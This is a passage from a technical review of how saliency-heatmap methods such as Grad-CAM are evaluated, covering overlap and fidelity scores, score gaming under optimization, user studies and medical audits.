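Both 2026 papers report deletion and insertion alongside overlap scores. For overlap, Shu uses IoU, the pointing game, pixel accuracy and average precision, while Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use IoU, the pointing game and its energy-based version. Neither paper reports average drop or average increase in its main comparison, although *JAFAR* still included both in 2025.

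Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also add a correction for object size, which they call lift:

lift = share of the heat inside the reference region / share of the image that the region fills

A uniform heatmap has a lift of 1. On brain scans, the median lift was 2.31 for SVD-Fusion CAM, 1.65 for Grad-CAM and 0.65 for XGrad-CAM, so XGrad-CAM typically put less heat on the tumour than a uniform map would. The maximum possible lift depends on the size of the target. It is 2.25 for a target that fills 44% of the image and 33 for one that fills 3%. The researchers nevertheless consider lift comparable across datasets.

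With their statistics, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues more directly address the inconsistency that Tomsett and colleagues found. Besides averages, they report how often one method beats another on the same image. SVD-Fusion CAM had a higher lift than HiResCAM, the strongest competitor, on 75% of the brain scans. Its average IoU was higher than LayerCAM's (15.4% against 14.7%), but it scored higher on only 44% of scans and the difference was not significant, so they claim no advantage on IoU. They also calculate IoU at three thresholds and report results separately for small and large objects.

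## What happens when a model or a heatmap is optimized for one score

Comparing finished heatmaps shows whether scores agree. A harder test is to optimize for one score and check whether the property it is meant to track improves too. A heatmap score may be a good guide only until someone optimizes for it, because the score could then rise without the property improving, much as a match held under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room.

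Researchers can retrain the network so that its heatmaps score better, or leave the network unchanged and search for a heatmap that scores better. Retraining may change which parts of the image the network uses, whereas searching changes only the heatmap.

### A training loss that raised overlap but not fidelity

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours as meningioma, glioma or pituitary. The researchers used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and radiologists had outlined the tumour in each slice. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no patient appeared in both the training and the test images.

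One version of the network used an ordinary classification loss. The other added Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, a loss that rewards heatmaps for following the image when it changes. During training, software crops each slice at random and sometimes flips it. The heatmap of the altered slice should match the original heatmap after the same crop and flip. If aᵢ is the original heatmap of slice i after this change, and bⱼ is the heatmap computed from altered slice j, the extra loss is:

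Lᵢ = −log [exp(sim(aᵢ, bᵢ)/0.5) / Σⱼ exp(sim(aᵢ, bⱼ)/0.5)]

Here sim is cosine similarity, and the sum covers all the slices in a training batch. The loss is small if a heatmap is more similar to its counterpart than to the heatmaps of other slices. The loss does not use the radiologists' outlines.

The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five groups. IROF, the third fidelity score, divides the image into 70 patches, removes them in order of average heat, and measures how far the class probability falls.

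| Measure | Ordinary loss | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both overlap scores rose for all three tumour types. Insertion improved, deletion worsened and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap with the tumour is not evidence of better fidelity.

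The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the spread between patient groups, and they cancel out, so insertion minus deletion is 0.37 for both networks. The consistency loss may have made the network more confident on altered images, which raises the area under both curves, without changing how faithful its heatmaps are.

The results for pituitary tumours also suggest that the fidelity scores partly measure the network's confidence. With ordinary training, the hottest pixel fell on the tumour in only 7% of these slices, yet this class had the best deletion area (0.07) and the best IROF (0.91), though the worst insertion area (0.43). The network probably loses confidence in this class when almost anything in the slice changes, which would improve the first two scores and worsen the third.

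The study covers one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed, so another training run might give different numbers. Some crops kept as little as 8% of the image and may have cut out the tumour. Earlier work also showed that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other information, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. Low overlap may therefore accurately reflect what the network uses.

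The loss in Akter and colleagues' experiment targets consistency, which they did not measure, and overlap rose only as a side effect. The experiment shows that overlap can improve without a matching gain in fidelity, but it doesn't test what happens when overlap itself is the target.

### Training networks to put heat on the object

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, made overlap the target. They trained networks on a weighted sum of two losses, one for wrong labels and one for heat in the wrong place:

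loss = classification loss + λ · localization loss

One study compared several localization losses on the PASCAL and COCO photographs. The "energy" loss is the negative of the share of heat inside the object's box, so minimizing it raises mass accuracy. The L1 loss is the average difference between the heatmap and a mask that is 1 everywhere inside the box, so minimizing it favors heat that fills the box. The energy loss did best on the energy-based pointing game and the L1 loss did best on IoU, which are the scores they most resemble. Training for one of these overlap scores therefore produces a different network than training for the other.

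The energy loss worked even with imprecise boxes. Enlarging them by up to 50% barely changed its results but clearly worsened those of the L1 loss. The energy loss also worked with few boxes. When only 25 PASCAL images (1% of the training set) had boxes, the share of heat inside the box rose by up to 23 points, while F1, here a measure of classification performance, fell by 0.3 points.

Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100 to test whether guidance changes what a network uses. In the training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so the background alone is enough to tell them apart. In the test images, both kinds of bird are equally likely to appear on either background. The researchers used boxes for 1% of the training images. They also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background and rewarding heat outside the box. The table shows accuracy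 averaged over four runs. The worst group is waterbirds on land.

| Training | Naming the bird, worst group | Naming the bird, all images | Naming the background, worst group | Naming the background, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

This is good evidence because accuracy on mismatched backgrounds doesn't depend on any heatmap. The reversed task also rules out the possibility that attention to birds helps on every task. But with two classes, 56.1% is only slightly better than chance, so the guided network must still rely heavily on the background.

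The networks in this table are B-cos networks, which are designed so that the heatmap shows exactly how much each pixel contributes to the output. Training can hardly change which pixels the heatmap highlights without changing the network's computation. For many networks, Grad-CAM heatmaps are not guaranteed to be exact, and even a heatmap that accounts exactly for a class score can mislead readers about the network's decision.

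### Moving the heat without changing the decision

For example, suppose the hospital network that detects a printed cross uses the original CAM design and has two classes, pneumonia and healthy. The cross adds 4 to the pneumonia score and nothing else affects either score, so the scores are 4 and 0, the probability of pneumonia is 0.98, and all the heat is on the cross. Now suppose training adds a feature map that responds to lungs and contributes 20 to both scores, making them 24 and 20. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the probability is still 0.98, but 20/24 of the pneumonia heatmap, or 83%, now lies on the lungs.

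Painting over the lungs leaves the probability at 0.98, while painting over the cross lowers it to 0.5. A fidelity test based on probabilities would therefore reveal the problem, but one based on raw scores would not, because painting over the lungs lowers the raw pneumonia score from 24 to 4.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with a penalty on any heatmap that differed from a pattern they had chosen. One pattern put the heat on a frame around the edge of the picture. By their own threshold, this worked for Grad-CAM on 82% to 97% of 10,000 validation images, depending on the network. Accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2% on ResNet-50, and by less than one percentage point on the other two. They also tried to swap the heatmaps for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained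 both. With Grad-CAM, this usually succeeded on ResNet-50 but almost always failed on DenseNet-121.

Fine-tuning might have changed what the networks used, in which case the new heatmaps would be right. To check this, Heo and colleagues computed AOPC curves on 10,000 images for a DenseNet-121 that they had fine-tuned to suppress the hottest regions of its heatmaps. When they removed regions in the order of the old heatmap, confidence fell at almost the same rate in the original and altered networks. Removing regions in the order of the new heatmap lowered confidence less than removing them in a random order. The altered network therefore still relied on the old regions, and its new heatmap was wrong. This check covered only one network and one kind of manipulation.

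Heo and colleagues worried that a developer who finds that an income-prediction model relies on race and sex might alter its explanations to hide this instead of correcting the model. The same kind of penalty could draw heat towards a tumour, and the higher overlap score would look like an improvement. A second attribution method may expose the change. When the researchers used Grad-CAM to move heat to the frame, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation met the same threshold on at most 6% of images. But this check isn't reliable, because manipulating relevance propagation on ResNet-50 also moved Grad-CAM's heat on 42% of images.

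### Overlap as a reward for a vision-language model

The idea of rewarding overlap has spread beyond convolutional networks. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. The training set has 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image that matters. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward adds together a score for a correct answer, a score for the required format, and the share of the heatmap inside the box.

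The heatmap sums each image patch's direct contributions to the words of the answer, counting only those that pass through the model's written reasoning. It ignores indirect contributions, so it requires little enough computation to use during training. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the most faithful map available.

For the version with 7 billion parameters, pointing accuracy rose from 24.49% to 38.63%, and the share of heat inside the box rose from 19.26% to 30.08%. A model trained without the heatmap reward reached 32.58% and 25.32%, so the reward accounts for roughly 6 of the 14 points gained in pointing accuracy. The reward also raised average performance on nine question-answering benchmarks by 1.5%. A model trained on the heatmap reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, averaged only 0.6% below the full method.

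The better answers suggest that the reward changed something useful in the model. They don't show that its heatmaps became more faithful, although Gong and colleagues treat overlap with the box as a measure of faithfulness. The deletion and insertion tests in their main text use a model from before this training. Such tests should be run after it, because Heo and colleagues' results show that a heatmap can be faithful before training and misleading once the training has rewarded its shape.

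### Searching for the best-scoring heatmap

If the network stays fixed, optimization cannot hide a shortcut by altering the model. The mildest form of such optimization is a search through formulas. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) presents SyCAM, a program that searches for the feature-map weights that maximize a score the user chooses. It starts with the weights used by Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM and combines them by adding, multiplying and setting negative values to zero.

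The best formula depended on the score. For VGG-16 on photographs of ten classes, a sum of all three kinds of weight did best on deletion, scoring 0.188 against 0.184 for Ablation-CAM (higher is better in this version of the test). On insertion, the search found nothing better than Score-CAM. On X-rays of COVID-19 patients, Grad-CAM with its weights raised to the fifth power had the best mass accuracy, at 0.161 against 0.157. The fifth power makes the largest weights dominate, which shrinks the heatmap to a more compact spot and raises the score without using any new information about the network.

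These gains are so small that some may be due to chance, especially because the search chose and scored its formulas on the same images. A formula that only combines a fixed set of coarse feature maps can do little to improve the heatmap or to exploit the score.

A neural network that draws the heatmap has far more freedom. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains such an "explainer" to minimize the deletion area minus the insertion area. Ordinary training can't do this directly, because the areas depend on the order of the pixels, which changes in jumps. The paper's method, AHA, replaces the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can be partly removed.

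Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer that ranks single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts. Like an adversarial attack, it might find scattered specks whose removal disrupts the classifier's prediction, and so score well without showing what the classifier normally uses. They therefore rank larger regions during training, vary their size and position, and penalize isolated hot spots.

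AHA was also tested on ROAD, a score it had not been trained for. The table compares four methods on a vision transformer, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. MDA also optimizes the insertion and deletion scores, but separately for each image. TIS and ViT-CX do not optimize them. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Optimized for insertion and deletion | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD difference |
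|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | No | 0.486 | 0.463 |
| TIS | No | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | Yes | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | Yes | 0.716 | 0.555 |

The columns are almost equal for the two methods that do not optimize the scores, but ROAD is much lower for the two that do. MDA leads TIS on the scores it optimizes but falls behind on ROAD, and AHA's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012. The two tests replace pixels differently, so their results need not match exactly. But the gap appears only for the optimized methods, which suggests that much of their advantage is specific to the scores they optimize.

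AHA's training rewarded both a better deletion area and a better insertion area. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, its deletion area was better than Grad-CAM's (0.174 against 0.275), but its insertion area was worse (0.591 against 0.627).

Schinagl and colleagues also cite AHA's good overlap with object outlines as a sign that its success is not an artefact of the training target. This is weak support because the explainer is built on DINOv3, a large vision network. Some of the neat outlines may come from what DINOv3 learned about objects in its own training, not from the classifier under study.

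Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train an explainer in a similar way. Their method, Ra-NEM, shows the classifier only the k hottest pixels, with k chosen at random, and rewards a high class probability. Averaged over four classifiers, insertion minus deletion was 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE. But on VGG-16, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts each heatmap in one step, without testing the classifier on that image, and so sometimes highlights the wrong area.

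### When a score is a legitimate target

Møller and colleagues argue that if insertion and deletion measure something desirable, optimizing them directly is more principled than using a heuristic. They also prove that if the best set of pixels at each size contains the best set at the next smaller size, the ranking with the largest insertion area selects the best set at every size. The three-region network meets this condition, since the best single region is A and the best pair is A and B. If B and C together scored 0.92 instead of 0.85, the best pair would leave out A, so no ranking could be best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who uses a single heatmap implicitly assumes it.

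For a fixed network, their defence is largely right. A heatmap with a larger insertion area identifies pixels that keep the class probability higher, and this is true of the network however the heatmap was made. But it is true for particular replacement values, and may not hold for other alterations to the image. Their proof also doesn't extend to ordinary deletion, because their deletion formula removes the least important pixels first.

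The defence doesn't work for overlap as a measure of fidelity, because object-detection software could produce a heatmap with perfect overlap without using the classifier at all. Overlap can still be a legitimate training target if the aim is a better network and the network's predictions provide the evidence of improvement, as they did for the waterbirds.

In the good cases, unlike the bad ones, the improvement also appears in something the optimization could not adjust directly. Some checks are too similar to the optimization target to show this. Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM beats RISE on ConvNeXt with black, blurred and random replacement pixels, but Ra-NEM's training used all three. ROAD is a more independent check, though it still removes pixels in order of heat.

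A planted shortcut provides an even more independent test. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses had a small white circle. Their explainer, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses. They then optimized its heatmaps for deletion and insertion on the altered classifier, and within five steps the highlighting moved towards the circle. In these examples, raising the score brought the heatmap closer to the known shortcut, but the evidence consists only of pictures, with no success rate.

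A tester could check Akter and colleagues' two brain-scan networks just as directly, without a heatmap. The tester could cover the tumour in each slice, then cover an equally large area elsewhere, and compare how far each network's probability falls. If the consistency loss made the network rely more on tumours, covering them should lower its probability more than it would without that loss.

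## Whether the scores predict usefulness to people

Researchers usually define interpretability by what a person can understand or do, but a fidelity test can't show whether anyone learns something from a heatmap. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) propose a testable definition, under which a network is interpretable if people can predict its output on new images. Other researchers ask whether people can tell when the network is wrong. If overlap or fidelity scores measure interpretability, people should do better at these tasks with higher-scoring heatmaps.

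### Judging whether the network is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay users and 11 machine learning experts photographs, each with the label a ResNet-34 network had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group of lay users saw only this, while the others also saw one kind of explanation, such as a Grad-CAM heatmap, a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high), or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table shows the lay users' average accuracy on ImageNet and on a harder set of 120 dog breeds.

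| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap from an object detector | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM improved accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.14 points. The nearest examples did significantly better than Grad-CAM there, but on the dog images the nearest examples and Extremal Perturbation both did significantly worse than confidence alone. All these accuracies are modest. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the images, half of them because of adversarial changes, so a user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

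Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Accuracy was then 84.79% with confidence alone and up to 88.77% with a heatmap. A simple rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 0.55 scored 80.79%. On the dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than such a rule.

Expertise did not obviously help. Five experts who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and six who saw nearest examples averaged 76.67%. The groups were very small, and no experts worked with confidence alone, so the result doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped them. A review of many such experiments, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that heatmaps did worse than confidence scores in most comparisons and usually worse than other kinds of explanation.

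### Overlap scores and a heatmap that ignores the classifier

Nguyen and colleagues also correlated three overlap scores with user accuracy on the photographs the network classified correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for box localization. For Grad-CAM on the dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

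A correlation of 0.22 means IoU accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. But only about two people judged each image-explanation pair, so the accuracy for a single image is very noisy, which would weaken any correlation. The analysis also left out the network's mistakes, where a good explanation might matter most. A simpler reason for the weak link is that people can recognise a familiar object without help. Users often judged labels correctly even when the heatmap barely overlapped with the object.

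PoolNet, the object detector in the table, serves as a control. It highlights whatever object stands out in a photograph without using the classifier that the user is judging, so its heatmaps contain no information about why the classifier chose its label. Yet PoolNet users did about as well as Grad-CAM users on both datasets, and they also outperformed the confidence rule on the weighted ImageNet photographs. Any benefit they got from the heatmaps must have come from something else, such as having their attention drawn to the object. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that these users rejected more labels than others did, which helped when the network was wrong.

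This is a problem for overlap as a measure of interpretability, because a program trained to find objects should also get high overlap scores. Even if overlap did predict user accuracy, the control suggests this might be because the heatmap helps people see the picture without helping them understand the network.

### Other tasks, other winners

Three further studies compared automatic scores with people's success at different tasks: *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), the study by Colin and colleagues, and *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which also covers explanations other than heatmaps.

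| Study | Participants | Task | Automatic scores | Link with people's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 331 | Judge whether a label is right | Three overlap scores | Weak or none |
| Biessmann and Refiano | 62 | Recognise an emotion in a partly hidden face | Network's performance on the same hidden faces | No consistent match |
| Colin and colleagues | 1,150 | Predict the network's output on new images | Deletion | None, or slightly negative |
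| Kim and colleagues | 950 | Pick the correct class from four heatmaps | Three overlap scores | No meaningful link |

Biessmann and Refiano showed people the hottest 5% to 60% of the pixels in a face and asked whether the face was happy or angry. People did best with guided backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then plain gradients. The methods had no stable ranking when the network itself classified the masked faces. The study did not test CAMs, and its task did not require people to understand the network. Guided backpropagation tends to trace edges, which probably makes a face easier to recognise. It also failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, so it may have helped people most while depending little on what the network had learned.

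Colin and colleagues designed their task to avoid this problem. Participants studied images with the network's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs on new images without seeing any heatmaps. They did this three times, with five images to study and seven to predict. A comparison group studied the same images without heatmaps, which gives a measure of usefulness:

utility = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them

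A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. The reported score combines the three rounds. Another control group saw heatmaps made without the network, which marked visually striking areas.

| Task | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Heatmap made without the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Two families of leaves | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Kit fox or red fox, from ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

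The husky network had learned to rely on backgrounds such as snow and grass. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted the network's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied no heatmaps. A heatmap that highlights the background overlaps little with the animal, so Grad-CAM was probably most useful where its overlap score would have been poor. On the leaves, Grad-CAM's advantage was not statistically significant, though SmoothGrad's was, and no method helped with the foxes.

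Deletion scores did not predict these results. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. With only six attribution methods, this is good evidence against a strong positive link between deletion performance and usefulness, but weak evidence for a negative one. Part of the reason may be that deletion tends to favour fine heatmaps, while people learned more easily from simple, coarse ones on the husky task.

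Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which regions of an image the network uses but not which features of those regions matter. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the ears' length, shape or colour matters. As support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But each task used only one pair of classes, so other differences between the tasks could also explain this result.

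Part of the trouble may be that a heatmap for "kit fox" doesn't show why the network scored that label above "red fox". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes fidelity scores for such comparisons. One removes the regions that supposedly favour one class over another and measures how the difference between the two class probabilities changes. This test is closer to the user's question, but the heatmap still shows only a location.

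### Knowing the network's choice without knowing whether it is right

Kim and colleagues' results distinguish two abilities that could each be called "understanding the network." In their main task, people saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for four possible classes, without the class names, and picked the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the network had predicted. In another task, people saw one prediction with its heatmap and decided whether to believe the prediction.

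| Result with Grad-CAM | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class (chance 25%) | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's class (chance 25%) | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misidentified a bird, people picked the network's answer more than twice as often as chance would predict, but they picked the correct answer hardly more often than chance. The heatmaps evidently gave some information about the network's choice but almost none about whether it was right. A faithful heatmap could easily have this effect, because when the network is mistaken, the heatmap shows the evidence for the mistake. People also believed about two thirds of the wrong bird predictions, which Kim and colleagues attribute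 to confirmation bias.

People's confidence in a prediction barely correlated with the heatmap's score on the pointing game, its energy-based version or IoU. Telling people the true class of the ImageNet photographs slightly lowered their accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that the class name may have led people to prefer heatmaps that covered the named object, a preference that would be a poor guide to the right answer.

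*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts and for hiding information that some networks use. This criticism concerns networks that compare images with stored examples. It applies less to the Grad-CAM task, in which people just choose one of four options.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores, people's abilities and people's opinions in one experiment. The participants were 166 graduates in information or communication technology, divided into three groups. Each group saw heatmaps from one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which alters segments of the image to find the important ones. The participants then estimated how accurate a network was on different classes. Grad-CAM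 helped them most, but guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores. The groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction. Some automatic scores were associated with people's estimates, but often in a counterintuitive way.

All these comparisons are weakened by the fact that attribution methods differ in coarseness and visual style as well as in fidelity. A faithful heatmap may fail because it is cluttered. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by varying only correctness. The researchers drew wavy lines with either a peak or a valley at a random position. They made the class depend on which of the two a line contained, so the real rule was known. They told 200 people that an AI had classified the lines, and showed each line with a heatmap that overlapped with the decisive stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials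 with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new lines.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (chance 50%) | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| Participants who described the right pattern | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

This is the clearest evidence that correctness matters to people, though the experiment used line charts and a simulated AI. Accuracy fell significantly at 70% correctness, but lowering correctness further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The results were inconclusive on whether 85% was worse than 100%. If published attribution methods differ by similarly small amounts, a better fidelity score may not noticeably help people. Overlap was a valid measure of correctness here because the rule was designed to depend on the reference region.

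Correct heatmaps were not enough either. With perfect overlap, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern. Some participants described the highlighting without mentioning the line beneath it.

Several experiments from 2026 also gave people tasks, but some had little to do with understanding a network. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw a heatmap beside a masked image and named the object. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps for images with at least two objects and chose the class the model was focusing on. Heatmaps that make the intended object easy to identify do well on both tasks, much as they do on overlap scores. PoolNet's heatmaps might do well on the naming task even though PoolNet has no access to the classifier.

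*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of vision transformers, avoids this confusion by counting separately how often people pick the true bird species and how often they pick the model's prediction. A person can recognise the bird without anticipating the model's error. *AtomEx* (2026) tests prediction with a scorecard that gives whole-number points to visual features, instead of a heatmap. People studied the scorecard and six solved examples, then predicted a classifier's yes-or-no answers for new photographs. They agreed with the classifier 60.4% of the time, which is better than chance but far below what someone with a working knowledge of its rule would score.

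### What ratings measure

Many papers ask people for their opinion of the heatmaps instead of giving them a task. For example, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks to resist adversarial attacks and smoothed their feature maps. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the resulting heatmaps as more sufficient and trustworthy. On one of the three datasets, the smoothed network classified 66.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 96.3% for a normally trained one. The smoothed network resisted attacks better, but a trust rating for a heatmap doesn't measure this trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attacks.

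Ratings are also a poor measure of understanding. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37% of people given the least accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's average accuracy was close to chance. Ratings were related to accuracy only in the group given fully correct heatmaps, and mainly among people who predicted well. Kim and colleagues' participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after learning how they had done. Costa and colleagues' vote on heatmaps of a chihuahua recorded only preferences, so it is also weak evidence of understanding.

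### Agreement with human attention

A third kind of score compares the heatmap with a map of where people look or what they consider informative. Unlike an outline of the object, such a map can give a dog's face more weight than its back. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier, 2024) defines interpretability as agreement between human maps and a network's heatmaps, measured by rank correlation. The human maps come from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of an image that best reveal the object.

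Chamas and colleagues replaced layers in eight networks with a new kind of convolution that learns how far apart to place its weights. They report that the score rose for seven of the eight with their own version of Grad-CAM, but for only five with ordinary Grad-CAM. The choice of attribution method mattered even more for the ConvFormer network, which scored −0.04 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.71 with the new version. The network was the same both times, so the score does not depend on the network alone. The new version also discards heatmap values below 0.3, a threshold they chose because it gave the best agreement with ClickMe.

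The attribution method may affect whether more accurate networks appear to agree less with people. Chamas and colleagues cite earlier work on 84 networks that found this trade-off, but they did not find it with Grad-CAM. They think the different methods explain the discrepancy.

Studies of eye movements use other formulas. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports five, including normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), which rescales the heatmap to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and averages it over the F points where people looked:

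NSS = (1/F) Σ (h(i) − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h), over the fixated points i

In the 16-cell toy heatmap used to explain the overlap scores, suppose people looked only at the two left-hand cells of the object, whose values are 1.0 and 0.6. These average 0.8, and the whole heatmap has a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of 0.305, so the NSS is (0.8 − 0.275) / 0.305 = 1.72. Chance would give a score of 0. As with overlap scores, a bias towards the centre can inflate the result, because people tend to look there. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports agreement after controlling for the average pattern of gaze on the other images.

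Agreement with human attention measures plausibility, so it would give a low score to a heatmap that correctly showed the husky network's reliance on snow. A high correlation also doesn't show that people can predict the network's output, which requires a separate test.

### Whether developers need something different

A defender of fidelity scores could reply that lay users are the wrong people to test. Developers can already recognise a fox, but they need to know when a network relies on snow, and a faithful heatmap may help them find out. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. Of their three tasks, Grad-CAM did best on the husky task, which is the closest to a developer's work. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, similarly found that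 heatmaps helped people notice some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output. Noticing a suspicious feature such as snow can be enough for a developer, who can then cover it and run the network again.

The reply is plausible, but these studies provide little direct evidence for it. The experts in Nguyen and colleagues' study checked labels instead of looking for faults. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowd workers did judge something a developer might ask about, which of two concepts mattered more to a network. With heatmaps, they were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Developers might have done better, especially if they could test their guesses on the network.

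Even if developers do benefit, this supports using faithful heatmaps, not choosing between methods by overlap or by small differences in deletion area.

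## What audits in medicine and industry report

Auditors apply heatmap scores to networks built for practical jobs, such as reading X-rays or inspecting silicon wafers. Because the images come from real patients and products, an audit can reveal faults that nobody planted. But auditors usually don't know which evidence the network uses, and many audits lack the controls that would help them find out.

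### Grad-CAM and radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference regions. Other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, so that the heatmaps' scores could be compared with human scores. The study covered ten findings and used ensembles of 30 networks. It included only findings that the networks had detected, so that classification errors would not lower the heatmaps' scores.

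Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but it did worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 preprint, its IoU was on average 26.6% lower than theirs and its pointing-game accuracy 29.4% lower, though some figures differ in the journal version. It did worst on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower and pointing-game accuracy 65.9% lower. The gap tended to be largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray.

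Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this pattern, since a small nodule can fit inside a single cell. The grid may also explain the results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network ranked an X-ray with a device above one without it about 97% of the time, yet the hottest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases. A tube is much narrower than a cell, so the hottest pixel can easily land beside it. The network may also have relied on something that often appears with the devices, and the overlap scores can't distinguish these explanations.

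For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. The radiologists evidently disagreed a good deal about where consolidation begins and ends, so the reference region was uncertain.

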